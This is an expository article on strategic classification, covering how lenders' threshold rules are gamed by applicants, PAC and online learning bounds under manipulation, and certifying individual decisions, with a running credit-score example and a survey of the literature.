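# Per-point correctness guarantees for classifiers that people try to game

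## Classifiers that people respond to, and what a guarantee on one decision means

Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning theory that studies decision rules whose subjects know the rule and can change the information it uses. In lending, the standard example, applicants know or can guess what raises a credit score, and some of those things have little to do with repaying a loan. Most results in the field bound the error rate across a whole population of such people. Theorists have paid much less attention to the separate problem of certifying that a particular decision is correct when the person it concerns helped choose the input.

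A fully transparent lender would publish which facts count, how many points each one brings, and the minimum score for a loan. The German credit bureau SCHUFA comes close. Its new score lies between 100 and 999 and is the sum of the points a person gets on twelve criteria. SCHUFA discloses the formula so that people can calculate their own score. Banks weigh the score together with other information, so the formula alone does not tell anyone whether they will get a loan. In 2022 SCHUFA still kept its formula secret, officially to prevent manipulation, according to Basic Thinking's *Score Simulator so will die Schufa ihr Image aufpolieren* (2022).

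That reason had some basis. In *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) reviews complaints from people who feel forced to consider the score when they choose providers and contracts. vzbv warns that these individual cases don't show how common the behaviour is. But secrecy is a weak defence. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) points out that a rule may leak and that outsiders can often work it out from its decisions. In the paper's example, the number of books in the parents' household predicts success at school quite well, but it stops doing so once an admissions office uses it, because parents fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

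### What the lender learns from data

A classifier is a function that takes a person's features, such as a score or a list of bank records, and returns one of two labels, here "accept" or "refuse". The learner trains the classifier and publishes the rule. The agent is the person the rule judges, who wants the positive label, "accept". The learner starts from training data, which consists of past borrowers' features and known outcomes. It fixes a hypothesis class, or set of candidate rules, in advance and searches only that set for the true rule.

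The running example is an invented small lender. It scores people in whole points from 0 to 100, and its hypothesis class contains every rule of the form "this person will repay if and only if the score is at least $t$". In its records, everyone with a score of 58 or less defaulted, everyone with 62 or more repaid, and nobody scored in between. The true threshold could therefore be 59, 60, 61 or 62, and the data cannot narrow it down further. Learning theorists call the set of rules that fit the data the version space, and the scores on which all those rules agree the agreement region.

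This reasoning assumes that the problem is realizable, meaning that some threshold rule classifies every borrower correctly. This is a strong assumption, and real credit data do not satisfy it. In *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, Lechner and Urner (2022) write $\eta(x)$ for the probability that a person with features $x$ has the positive label, and call labels deterministic when $\eta(x)$ is always 0 or 1. A credit score estimates a probability between 0 and 1. Of two people with a score of 60, one may repay and the other not, and then no function of the score can be right about both. The example assumes realizability because it makes the effect of agents' behaviour easier to see, but much of what a learner can guarantee about a single person depends on this assumption.

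A second assumption is that the people in the training data had not yet reacted to the rule. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020) make it explicit in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, where the training data are unaltered and agents change their features only once the classifier is in use. A lender that retrains each year on applicants who have studied last year's rule does not meet this assumption. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) study a learner in roughly the lender's position, which updates its rule as people arrive and sees only the features they choose to show.

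### The game between learner and agent

Hardt and colleagues model the situation as a game with two moves. The learner first publishes a classifier $f$, which assigns $+1$ (accept) or $-1$ (refuse) to each possible set of features. The agent sees $f$ and may then change its original features $x$ at a cost $c(x, z)$, where $z$ is the report, meaning the features the classifier receives. The learner applies $f$ to the report and wants the result to match $h(x)$, the true label of the original features. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (here the learner) commits to a move and a follower (the agent) responds.

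The two sides know different things. In the version of the game that concerns learning, the learner knows the cost function and has a sample of labelled cases, and has to guess the rest of $h$. The agent needs to know only $f$ and the costs. It picks the report with the highest benefit net of cost, its best response:

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{z}\,\bigl[f(z) - c(x,z)\bigr].$$

Going from refusal to acceptance raises the first term from $-1$ to $+1$, so acceptance is worth 2 in these units. An agent whom the rule already accepts has nothing to gain by moving and stays put. An agent whom it refuses finds the lowest-cost move that would get them accepted, makes it if the cost is less than 2, and stays put if the cost is more. Agents never move part of the way, because getting closer to the line without crossing it has a cost and no benefit.

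Lechner and Urner write the same idea with a free parameter. Let $f$ take the values 0 and 1 and let acceptance be worth $\gamma$ to the agent, who then maximises $\gamma f(z) - c(x,z)$. All that matters for whether a person can get in is which reports cost at most $\gamma$. These form the agent's reach, also known as the manipulation set:

$$R(x) = \{\,z : c(x,z) \le \gamma\,\}.$$

If the cost grows in proportion to distance, an agent's reach is a ball around its original features. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses a cost of $c\,\lVert z-x\rVert$ with acceptance worth 2, which gives every agent a radius of $2/c$. In the running example, changing the score by one point costs 0.4, so agents can raise or lower their score by up to 5 points.

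A move of exactly 5 points leaves an agent no better or worse off. Hardt and colleagues assume that the agent then stays put, while Shen and colleagues assume that the agent moves. The example follows the second convention, so a person at 57 will move to 62. A statement about that person depends entirely on this choice, although an error rate over a large population hardly changes with it.

Many features have no natural distance between them. A person either can or cannot open a second credit card or change jobs, for example. Theorists model such cases with a manipulation graph, which has one node for each possible set of features and an arrow from $x$ to $x'$ if a person with features $x$ can present as $x'$. A person's reach is then their own node and every node its arrows point to. In *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) assume that no node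 has more than some number $k$ of outgoing arrows, because unlimited options would make even very simple rules impossible to learn. They also study the case in which the learner does not know the graph. In their example, a lender sees a customer's credit score but does not know whether that customer could raise it most easily by opening more credit cards, earning a higher salary or finding a job after being unemployed.

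Unlike a cost function, the graph shows which moves an agent can make but not what each move costs. Suppose the lender accepts scores of 62 and above, and a person at 60 can reach 62, 63, 64 and 65. If each point has a cost, the person stops at 62. With a graph, the model needs an added rule for choosing among the four. Hutton and colleagues fix one, and Cohen and colleagues mostly let the choice be arbitrary. The choice matters to a lender who wants to infer a person's original score from the reported one.

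The measure of success is the strategic loss. For one agent with original features $x$ and true label $y$ it is 1 if the decision on the agent's report is wrong and 0 otherwise:

$$\ell(f; x, y) = \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(\Delta(x)) \neq y\bigr].$$

Its average over the population is the share of wrong decisions once everyone has responded. Lechner and Urner use the same term for a stricter quantity that also counts a loss whenever someone has to move to get accepted, even if that person deserved acceptance. They want to account for the burden on qualified people who must spend effort to look qualified. Here the term means only error on the reports.

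### Accepting at 62

Suppose the lender publishes the most cautious rule that fits its data, which accepts everyone with a score of at least 62. If nobody could change their score, every acceptance would be correct wherever the true threshold lies. The only possible mistakes would be refusals of people with scores between 59 and 61 who would have repaid.

Now agents respond to the rule "accept at 62". Everyone with an original score from 57 to 61 can raise it to 62, and does. Someone at 56 could reach only 61, which would still be rejected, so they stay at 56. The rule therefore accepts everyone whose original score is 57 or higher. Accepting people at 57 and 58 is always an error, since the data rule out a threshold as low as 58. Accepting people at 59, 60 and 61 is an error only if they fall below the true threshold. The table lists the original scores that get a wrong decision under this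 rule. Its last column is for an adversary, an agent who can also change their score by up to 5 points but wants the lender to be wrong.

| True threshold | Nobody moves | Agents who want the loan | Agents who want an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 59, 60, 61 | 57, 58 | 57 to 66 |
| 60 | 60, 61 | 57, 58, 59 | 57 to 66 |
| 61 | 61 | 57 to 60 | 57 to 66 |
| 62 | none | 57 to 61 | 57 to 66 |

The errors in the second column are all wrong refusals, and those in the third are all wrong acceptances. Hutton and colleagues state more generally that a best response hurts the learner only when the agent's true label is negative. A qualified person whom the rule would have refused, and who moves to get in, corrects the lender's mistake. With the threshold at 59, gaming even lowers the number of misjudged scores from three to two. This drop is specific to this rule and threshold (at 62, gaming raises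 the number from none to five), but it shows that movement doesn't always cause errors.

### Random noise and adversaries

Noise in the records would have a different effect. Suppose the bureau's figures are off by a whole number of points from minus 5 to plus 5, with all eleven errors equally likely. A person at 57 would then show up as 62 one time in eleven, whereas an agent at 57 who wants the loan reaches 62 every time. A person at 64 would fall below the cut-off of 62 three times in eleven, whereas an agent at 64 who wants the loan never does. Noise also does not depend on the rule. If the lender raises its cut-off to 65, the distribution of noisy scores stays the same, while agents who respond to the rule gather at 65 instead of 62. A learner can therefore estimate the effect of noise once and keep using the estimate, but it cannot do this for agents' responses to a rule it has not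 yet published.

The adversary, at the other extreme, has the same reach as everyone else but uses it in whichever direction produces a mistake. People from 62 to 66, all of whom would repay, drop to 61 or lower so that the lender wrongly refuses them. Those between the threshold and 61 stay where they are, and the lender wrongly refuses them too. The lender misjudges ten scores whatever the threshold, as the last column of the table shows.

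Sundaram and colleagues put all of these agents into one formula. Each has a number $r$ for how much it prefers the positive label, and maximises

$$r\cdot\mathbf{1}[f(z)=+1] - c(z;x).$$

If $r=0$ for everyone, nobody moves and the problem is ordinary classification. If $r=1$ for everyone, the agents are the loan applicants of Hardt and colleagues. An adversary has $r=1$ when its true label is negative and $r=-1$ when it is positive. Mixed preferences also occur without hostility. Sundaram and colleagues note that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people with paid leave tended to want a test, while some low-income workers without leave preferred not to have one for fear of losing pay. The assumption that everyone wants the positive label therefore depends on the domain, and while it seems safe for loans, it would not be for medical tests, audits or jury service.

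According to Shen and colleagues, early work on manipulated inputs studied adversaries, agents who try to mislead the learner and do not care which label they get. Preparing for an adversary also protects against any other opponent who can make the same changes, but it lowers accuracy. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, measured this effect on a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. A neural network trained against an adversary labelled 79.8% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 93.1% for a network trained in the normal way. The adversarially trained network scored 45.5% against an adversary and 69.9% on average against opponents who gained from only one particular wrong label per category. These results are averages and concern pictures, but the same reasoning applies to guarantees on single decisions, because every move the learner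 has to allow for is another way a report could be misleading. Excluding moves that no applicant would want to make should therefore let the learner guarantee more decisions.

### Gaming and improvement

We have assumed so far that a person's true label stays with their original score, so someone who climbs from 57 to 62 still will not repay. Changing one's features without changing the true label is gaming, while a change that also changes the true label is improvement. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with cheating on an exam, which is gaming, and studying for it, which is improvement.

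Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turned this contrast into a definition. Their question is counterfactual: given that this person started with features $x$, what label would she have had if she had changed them to $\Delta(x)$? The improvement that a rule $f$ brings about in people with features $x$ is then

$$I(f;x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Y_{X:=\Delta(x)} \mid X=x\,\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Y \mid X=x\,\bigr],$$

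the expected label after the response minus the expected label before it. If an agent's response changes the prediction but not the label, it is gaming. Their example is a software company that favours applicants with many open-source contributions. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who respond to the rule improve. If good engineers merely happen to contribute more, the applicants who respond to it are gaming. Both stories fit the same data on past applicants, so the company cannot tell from a correlation which one it is in.

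Whether the lender is right to accept someone depends on whether that person gamed the classifier or really improved. If the person who goes from 57 to 62 is gaming, accepting them is wrong for every threshold that the data allow. If the whole change is real improvement, their true score is now 62, and accepting them is right because every threshold that the data allow is at or below 62. The lender sees the same report in both cases. The classical model and the running example both assume that every change is gaming. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) allows both manipulation and improvement in one model, which is surely closer to how people deal with a credit score.

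The definition of gaming does not imply wrongdoing, and Hardt and colleagues describe it as behaviour that is neither dishonest nor against the rules. One consumer in vzbv's review complains of losing points for regularly switching to cheaper providers. If that person stops switching and regains the points, with no change in their ability to pay bills, this counts as gaming, though most people would blame the criterion. Whether a change counts as gaming can also depend on how the true label is defined. Cohen and colleagues let the label reflect both a person's current state and their power to change it. With such a label, a student who can and will study hard is positive from the start, and studying changes only the features.

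### A guarantee on average and a guarantee on one decision

Suppose 10,000 people apply to the lender that accepts at 62, and 200 of them get the wrong decision. The lender can truthfully say that 2% of its decisions are wrong. But all 200 started between 57 and 61 and, because each point takes effort or money to gain, stopped at exactly 62. If 500 people show a score of 62, then 40% of the decisions about them are wrong, and none of the others are. The figures are invented, but the concentration follows from the model. Errors from gaming tend to pile up at the lowest score that gets the loan, rather than spreading out on both sides of the line as errors from noise do, and an average over all applicants hides this.

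Reporting the 40% as well would help, but it is still an average over a group, so we still would not know whether the woman at the counter with a 62 is one of the 200. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) makes this point about data-driven rules in general. Training methods minimise average error and evaluators measure average accuracy, so even an excellent rule is not guaranteed to suit a particular person.

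A certificate instead guarantees that one particular decision is correct if the listed assumptions hold. Suppose an applicant shows a score of 70, and every threshold that fits the training data is at or below 62. Assume that the true rule is a threshold, that the training data are accurate, that nobody can shift a score by more than 5 points, and that shifting it does not change whether the person repays. The applicant's original score was then at least 65, which is above every possible threshold, so the applicant will repay and accepting is correct. This argument does not use probability or depend on how many other people apply or what they are like.

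The same argument cannot certify a decision for the applicant who shows 62. That person may have started at 62 and be creditworthy under every surviving threshold, or started at 57 and be creditworthy under none. A learner that certifies only decisions it can guarantee must abstain here, giving no certified decision and perhaps sending the case to a human. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, remark that a learner that always abstains never certifies anything false but is useless. A certificate scheme should therefore be judged on both the correctness of its certified decisions and its coverage, the share of cases that receive one.

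The 2% figure rests on assumptions too, chiefly that future applicants resemble past ones. But it describes applicants as a group, while a certificate covers a single decision, and this difference matters most to people who have to dispute or inspect a decision. One man in vzbv's review writes that he has more than 300,000 euros at hand and no debts, and feels wronged by a score of 695. Another asked SCHUFA to review his score and, by his account, learned only that it was correct and could not be changed. Under European data protection law, a score that decisively determines whether someone gets a contract counts as an automated decision, and that person has a right to human review, to put their own view and to contest the outcome. The law does not require certificates. But a 2% error rate is a poor reply to someone contesting a decision, because his could be one of the errors. A certificate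 would at least give him a list of premises, any of which he could challenge.

An auditor has a related difficulty. Checking an error rate requires outcomes, and there are none for applicants the lender refused, because they had no loan to repay. But the auditor can examine a certificate's premises separately. They can test whether outcomes in the training data switch once as the score rises, investigate how those data were produced, and try to find out how many points a determined applicant can gain in a few months.

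Cen and Raghavan argue that a decision-maker who could tell in advance which people a rule gets wrong would correct the rule for them and would hardly need it. A certificate requires less knowledge, because it only identifies some people for whom the rule must be right if the premises hold, and leaves the rest undecided. It offers no protection when a premise fails. For example, an applicant who starts at 57 and finds a way to gain 13 points also shows a 70, receives the same certificate as the others, and defaults.

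## What existing results guarantee: low error on average

Most theory about learning from data concerns how many examples a learner needs before its rule does well on average. The standard framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner draws a random sample of labelled cases from a population, picks a rule, and applies it to new cases from the same population. It succeeds if the rule's error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the best rule in the hypothesis class. Random samples are sometimes unrepresentative, so the learner is allowed to fail with a small probability $\delta$. If a lender chooses $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, at least 95% of the samples it might have drawn lead to a rule within one percentage point of the best. A class is PAC learnable if, for each $\varepsilon$ and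 $\delta$, a single finite sample size is enough for every population.

The usual way to pick a rule is empirical risk minimisation, which means taking whichever rule in the class makes the fewest errors on the sample. How much data this needs depends on how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can produce every labelling of them, and its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set it shatters. The lender's threshold rules can shatter one score, because a threshold can fall on either side of it. They cannot shatter two, because no threshold accepts the lower score and refuses the higher one. Their VC dimension is therefore 1. Rules that compare a weighted sum of $n$ features with a cut-off have VC dimension $n+1$.

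A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension $d$ is finite. Up to constant factors, the best learner needs

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\ \text{ cases if the problem is realizable, and }\ \frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^{2}}\ \text{ if it may not be.}$$

Halving the permitted error thus doubles the data needed in the first case and quadruples it in the second. Both formulas assume that new cases look like the sample, and agents who respond to the published rule break this assumption.

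### How ordinary risk minimisation fails

*Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example with three possible sets of features. Half the population has features $x_1$ and a negative label, and the other half has $x_2$ and a positive label. Nobody has $x_3$. An agent with $x_1$ can report $x_2$, and an agent with $x_2$ can report $x_3$, but an agent with $x_1$ cannot report $x_3$.

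Ordinary risk minimisation picks a rule that refuses $x_1$ and accepts $x_2$, because it makes no mistakes on the sample. Once the learner publishes the rule, everyone at $x_1$ reports $x_2$ and gets accepted, so half of all decisions are wrong. More data would not help. A rule that accepts only $x_3$ would make no mistakes, because agents at $x_2$ can move to $x_3$ and agents at $x_1$ cannot. Ordinary risk minimisation would never choose this rule, because it gets half the cases wrong on the unaltered sample.

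The lender would do no better. Even if the lender learned from unlimited records that the true threshold is exactly 62, ordinary risk minimisation would set the cut-off at 62, which lets in everyone from 57 up.

Zhang and Conitzer's remedy is to score each candidate rule by what would happen if the people in the sample responded to it. If $R(x)$ is an agent's reach and rules take the values 0 and 1, the quantity to minimise is

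$$\hat\ell_S(f)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbf{1}\Bigl[\max_{z\in R(x)} f(z)\neq y\Bigr].$$

If the lender publishes a cut-off of $s$, it accepts everyone whose original score is at least $s-5$. Cut-offs from 64 to 67 therefore make no strategic errors on its records, whereas ordinary risk minimisation would give a cut-off from 59 to 62. The learner has to know the agents' original features and their reach to calculate this.

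To find how much data this method needs, Zhang and Conitzer replace each rule with its effective rule, which accepts everyone who can reach a report that the original rule accepts. Strategic learning with the original class then becomes ordinary learning with the class of effective rules. They prove that the method needs a sample size proportional to the VC dimension of this effective class, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

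The effective class can be much simpler than the original. In one example, a non-profit wants to offer a product to people with low savings, and customers can hide savings but cannot invent them. Everyone who has at least the smallest balance the non-profit accepts can therefore get in. This reduces the class of all possible rules, which has infinite VC dimension, to a class of thresholds with VC dimension 1. The effective class can also be far more complex than the original, with infinite VC dimension when the original has dimension 1. In that case, the original class is learnable only if people don't change their features in response to the classifier.

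One way to avoid this is to use only incentive-compatible rules, under which no agent gains by moving. Zhang and Conitzer show that the sample size then depends on the size of the largest set of feature vectors none of which can reach another through any chain of moves, and that no hypothesis class is needed. If moves are transitive, meaning that whoever can reach $B$ can also reach everything reachable from $B$, this restriction does not reduce the accuracy that can be achieved. The lender's case is not transitive, because 57 can reach 62 and 62 can reach 67, but 57 cannot reach 67. Under any cut-off between 1 and 100, someone just below it would gain by moving, so the only incentive-compatible rules are to accept everyone or to refuse everyone, which are easy to learn but useless to a lender.

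Lechner and Urner take a less drastic approach and count people who have to move to get accepted as part of the loss. They prove that every class with finite VC dimension is learnable under this loss if the learner is improper, meaning it may output a rule from outside the class. They also bound how much the loss can change if the learner works with a slightly wrong manipulation graph. But "learnable" only means that the learner gets close to the best available rule, which may not be good. Suppose the true threshold is 62. If the lender accepts at 62, people with scores from 57 to 61 count towards the loss because they get in. If it accepts at 67, people with scores from 62 to 66 count because they have to move. Any cut-off in between also puts five scores in the loss, and a cut-off outside this range puts in more. The lender can choose which people count, but it can make the total small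 only if few people have scores near the threshold.

### Which costs keep a class learnable

The effective class can be more complex than the original, so theorists have looked for conditions on agents' moves that limit its complexity. Sundaram and colleagues define a strategic VC dimension, which also covers populations where some people prefer the negative label. It is the largest number of agents, each with given features and a given preference, for whom the published rules can produce every possible combination of outcomes. If this dimension is $d$, risk minimisation on the strategic loss needs about $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ cases.

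They then work out the dimension for particular costs. It is at most 2 for any hypothesis class if the cost is separable, as Hardt and colleagues assumed. A separable cost is one number for the destination minus another for the starting point, or zero if that difference is negative. For linear rules on $n$ features, if a given change costs everyone the same, the dimension is at most $n+1$, the same as without strategic behaviour. If the cost of the same change can vary with the agent's starting point, the dimension is infinite even with two features. This is a worrying result because raising a credit score surely costs some people more than others. Even when a small sample suffices, finding the best linear rule can be computationally intractable. Sundaram and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard with uniform costs and arbitrary preferences.

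Cohen and colleagues let the options differ from agent to agent. If no agent has more than $k$ options and the learner knows the manipulation graph, the strategic VC dimension is roughly $d\log k$, where $d$ is the ordinary VC dimension. The logarithm comes from a counting argument. Any $m$ agents can together show at most $m(k+1)$ different sets of features, and how a rule labels these sets determines who gets in. A standard lemma implies that a class of VC dimension $d$ can label $N$ points in at most about $(eN/d)^d$ ways. Shattering the $m$ agents requires $2^m$ patterns, so it is possible only if $2^m$ is at most about $(em(k+1)/d)^d$, which fails once $m$ is much larger than $d\log k$.

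So every learnable class remains learnable when the number of options is limited, and going from ten options to a thousand only triples its logarithm. If the learner knows only that the true graph is on a finite list, Cohen and colleagues still obtain a finite bound in the realizable case, with an extra term that grows with $k$ and with the logarithm of the list's length.

Continuous features give every agent infinitely many options, so this bound no longer applies. A simple reach, such as a fixed distance in either direction, is not enough to guarantee a similar bound. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) proves this by constructing a class of rules on the real line that has VC dimension 1, but whose effective class has infinite VC dimension for every positive reach.

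A simplified version of their construction has four rules. One accepts nothing, one accepts only the point 1.1, one accepts only 2.01, and one accepts only 1.11 and 2.11. No two rules accept the same point, so the class cannot shatter two points, which would take one rule that accepts both and another that accepts only the first. But if one agent starts at $1\tfrac13$, another starts at $2\tfrac13$, and each can move by up to one third, the four rules let in neither agent, only the first, only the second, and both, respectively. The effective rules therefore produce all four patterns. With more decimal places, the same construction works for any number of agents.

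Nobody would use these rules for lending, because they accept isolated points and refuse everything around them. The positive results of Filmus and colleagues exclude such constructions by requiring a finite description. If a single formula built from arithmetic, exponentials, comparisons and the phrases "there exists" and "for all" defines every rule in the class through some number $k$ of adjustable parameters, and another such formula defines each agent's reach, the strategic problem is learnable. In the realizable case, any rule that fits the sample after responses will do once the sample size is of order

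$$\frac{k\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)+K}{\varepsilon}.$$

The proof shows that the constant $K$ exists but does not give its value. Filmus and colleagues derive explicit bounds for formulas that use only polynomials and no "there exists" or "for all". The condition covers linear rules, decision trees and neural networks with common activation functions, along with most standard measures of distance. It allows an agent's reach to depend on the starting point, but excludes reaches that oscillate without limit. For realistic rules and reaches, strategic behaviour therefore rarely makes learning impossible, although learning may require more data.

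The theorem concerns only whether an agent can reach an accepted report. The error rate does not depend on which report the agent then chooses, and Filmus and colleagues leave that choice for future work.

### Learning from one applicant at a time

PAC results assume a sample collected before the learner publishes a rule. In online learning, agents arrive one by one. The learner publishes a rule, the agent responds, and the learner then sees the true label and may change the rule. Theorists assume nothing about where the agents come from, so an adversary may even pick them in the order that hurts the learner most. A mistake bound is the largest number of wrong decisions the learner can make over any realizable sequence, meaning one where some rule in the class would have made no mistakes if every agent had responded to it. A lender does not fully fit this setting, because it never learns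 the true labels of the applicants it refuses.

Without strategic behaviour, a learner can follow the majority vote of all rules that are still consistent with what it has seen. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of those rules, so a learner that starts with $N$ rules makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes. With about a hundred possible cut-offs, the lender would make at most six. The smallest mistake bound that any learner can guarantee is the Littlestone dimension, which is defined using a tree of cases with one branch for each answer. An adversary presents a case, declares the learner's answer wrong, and follows the branch for the other answer to the next case. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree in which every path fits some rule in the class.

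*Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) studies the case where each agent has a different reach that the learner does not know. The results depend on what the learner sees. A teacher who sets a take-home exam may know each student's ability beforehand. A college that requires applicants to submit all their test results, but counts only the best one, sees the original features after it has announced its rule. A lender usually sees only the report. The table gives the order of growth of the worst-case bounds for a class of $N$ rules, omitting smaller factors.

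| Reach | What the learner sees | Mistakes | Sample size for PAC learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of unknown radius | Original features before it picks a rule, report afterwards | $\log N$ | $\log N/\varepsilon$ |
| Ball of unknown radius | Both, but only afterwards | $N$ | $(\log N)^2/\varepsilon$; $N/\varepsilon$ if the output must come from the class |
| Ball of unknown radius | Only the report | $N$ | Unknown; $N/\varepsilon$ for learners that use only their mistakes |
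| Ball of unknown radius | Neither | $N$ | $N/\varepsilon$ |
| Any other shape | Any of the above | $N$ | $N/\varepsilon$ |

In the first row, the learner measures the distance from the agent's original features to the nearest point that each surviving rule accepts, and publishes the rule with the median distance. If that rule rejects an agent whose true label is positive, the agent could not move far enough to satisfy it, or any rule whose accepted points are at least as far away. The perfect rule would have accepted this agent, so the learner can discard all of those rules, which are at least half of the surviving ones. If the published rule wrongly accepts an agent, the learner can instead discard every rule whose accepted points are at least as close.

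Shao and colleagues use a star-shaped example to show why this method fails if the learner sees the original features too late. A hub is at distance 1 from each of $N$ tips, and each rule in the class accepts exactly one tip. If the learner refuses everyone, the adversary sends a qualified agent who starts at the hub and can move a distance of 1, so every rule would have accepted them. If the learner accepts the hub, the adversary sends an unqualified agent there who cannot move. The learner is wrong in both cases and cannot eliminate any rule. If it accepts some tip, the adversary sends an unqualified agent who starts at that tip and cannot move, which eliminates only one rule. With a thousand rules, a learner makes at most nine mistakes in the ordinary problem. Here, a deterministic learner can make 999, which is also the most it would make by trying the rules one after another.

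If the learner knows the manipulation graph, the class no longer has to be finite. Cohen and colleagues show that a deterministic learner that sees only reports makes about $dk$ mistakes in the worst case, where $d$ is now the Littlestone dimension, compared with $d\log k$ for one that sees the original features first. The gap arises because wrongly approving someone gives the learner less information than wrongly refusing them. Someone the lender refuses had no reason to change their score, so their report shows the original. But someone who reports 62, gets a loan and defaults may have started anywhere from 57 to 62.

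Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Strategic Littlestone Dimension*, build this asymmetry into the tree. Each node has one branch for a wrong refusal and one for every report at which a wrong acceptance could occur. After a wrong acceptance, a rule remains a candidate if it would have refused at least one of the agents who could have made that report. For every class and every graph, the depth of the deepest such tree exactly equals the optimal number of mistakes for deterministic learners. Earlier bounds could be far off. For example, if every agent can report anything, a rule that accepts any report accepts everyone, so the learner has all the information it needs after one mistake, yet the bounds based on $k$ are infinite. If no rule in the class is perfect, the guarantee of Ahmadi and colleagues is much weaker, because it multiplies the errors of the best rule by the largest number of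 options that any agent has.

Randomising the choice of rule helps in some of these cases. Hutton and colleagues assume a known graph and a learner that draws its rule at random but reveals it before the agent responds. They bound the expected number of mistakes over $T$ agents by about $\sqrt{Td\log k}$, which is lower than the deterministic bound when $T$ is small. They also prove the first lower bound for randomised learners, which shows that the advantage disappears in the worst case once $T$ exceeds $dk^2$.

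The gain is larger when no rule in the class is perfect. The new algorithm makes about $\sqrt{T\log N}$ more mistakes than the best of $N$ rules, as in ordinary online learning. The previous best bound was of order $T^{3/4}$. For 10,000 applicants and 100 rules, ignoring constants, the bound falls from about 1,900 extra mistakes to about 215. The learner achieves this by occasionally accepting everyone, which gives the agent no reason to change its features, so the learner sees the original ones. A bank would have to lend to whoever applies at randomly chosen times. The rule that accepts everyone need not belong to the class, and Hutton and colleagues prove that no learner restricted to the class can match the new rate.

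None of these mistake bounds is finite for cut-offs on a continuous scale, because an adversary can keep presenting an applicant in the middle of the remaining gap. Shen and colleagues therefore assume a margin, a positive distance between the original features of qualified and unqualified agents. They study linear rules and assume that the learner knows how far agents can move. They build on earlier work on a strategic version of the perceptron, a classic learning algorithm. They show that the learner can take any linear rule that is correct on the original features and make it correct on the reports by moving the line outwards by the agents' maximum reach. For the lender, this means adding five points to the cut-off.

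The learner still has to find the right line from reports alone. When an agent shows up exactly on the published line and turns out to be unqualified, the algorithms of Shen and colleagues move that data point back by the full reach before learning from it. Their main algorithm then looks for the line with the widest margin. It makes finitely many mistakes and causes finitely many manipulations, whereas the strategic perceptron may cause infinitely many manipulations. If the margin is wide enough, qualified people don't have to move because they already start past the published line. In the lender's records, the widest-margin line is at 60, halfway between 58 and 62, so the algorithm would publish 65. Repayers from 62 to 64 would still have to move. The gap in the records would have to be at least ten points wide for no repayer to have to move.

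### What a strategic loss of 1% allows

Suppose the true threshold is 62 and the lender accepts at 61, which is also consistent with its records. Of 10,000 applicants, 100 have original scores from 56 to 61. All of them show a 61, get a loan and default, and the lender makes no other mistakes. Its strategic loss is 1%, but it was wrong about every applicant who showed a 61.

Now suppose that it accepts at 67 instead. The strategic loss is zero, and everyone who shows exactly 67 started between 62 and 67 and repays. The strategic losses of the two rules differ by only one percentage point, but the applicants who show just enough points to get a loan all default under the first rule and all repay under the second. A PAC guarantee with $\varepsilon=1\%$ is compatible with either rule.

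A bound on the average loss also limits the error within a group, but the limit is weak for small groups. If a group makes up a share $p$ of all applicants and the strategic loss is at most $\varepsilon$, then at most a fraction $\varepsilon/p$ of the decisions about that group are wrong. With a loss of 1%, this gives a useful limit of 5% for a group of 20% of applicants. For the 1% of applicants who showed a 61, the limit is 100%, so it guarantees nothing about them. The bound on the loss also holds only with probability $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, and a lender cannot tell from its sample whether it holds.

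The problem remains even when the lender takes people's responses into account during learning. If the true threshold is 62, an incentive-aware lender might accept at 64, a threshold that also makes no strategic errors on its records. The people who show a 64 then started between 59 and 64, and those who started between 59 and 61 will default. If hardly anyone starts between 62 and 64, nearly everyone accepted with a 64 will default, yet the overall loss can still be tiny.

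Mistake bounds limit the total number of errors on every realizable sequence, without averaging over a population, but they do not certify individual decisions. If the bound is six mistakes, the next applicant could still be one of the six. The exception is a learner that has already made as many mistakes as its bound allows, since all its later decisions must be correct. But the learner cannot make this happen sooner, and the remaining mistakes may come thousands of applicants later or never.

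## Certified correctness when nobody changes the input

Suppose for now that every applicant shows the lender their original score. The lender still does not know the true threshold, so it can certify only some of its decisions. Work on which decisions can be certified goes back to *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988), which changed the PAC model so that a program may answer "I don't know" but may never answer wrongly.

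Rivest and Sloan wanted to teach a computer complicated concepts piece by piece. One of their examples is who counts as a dependent under US tax law, which depends on age, income, family relationship and college attendance. A teacher gives examples of a simple piece, such as "my child or my parent", and later of pieces that build on it. If the learner gets an early piece slightly wrong, the error spreads to all the later ones. The learner therefore keeps a list of every formula that fits the examples of a piece, and in later lessons it uses only examples on which all the formulas in each earlier list agree. Instead of guessing, the finished program may leave some cases undecided, such as whether a great-great-great-granddaughter is a dependent if all the generations in between have died.

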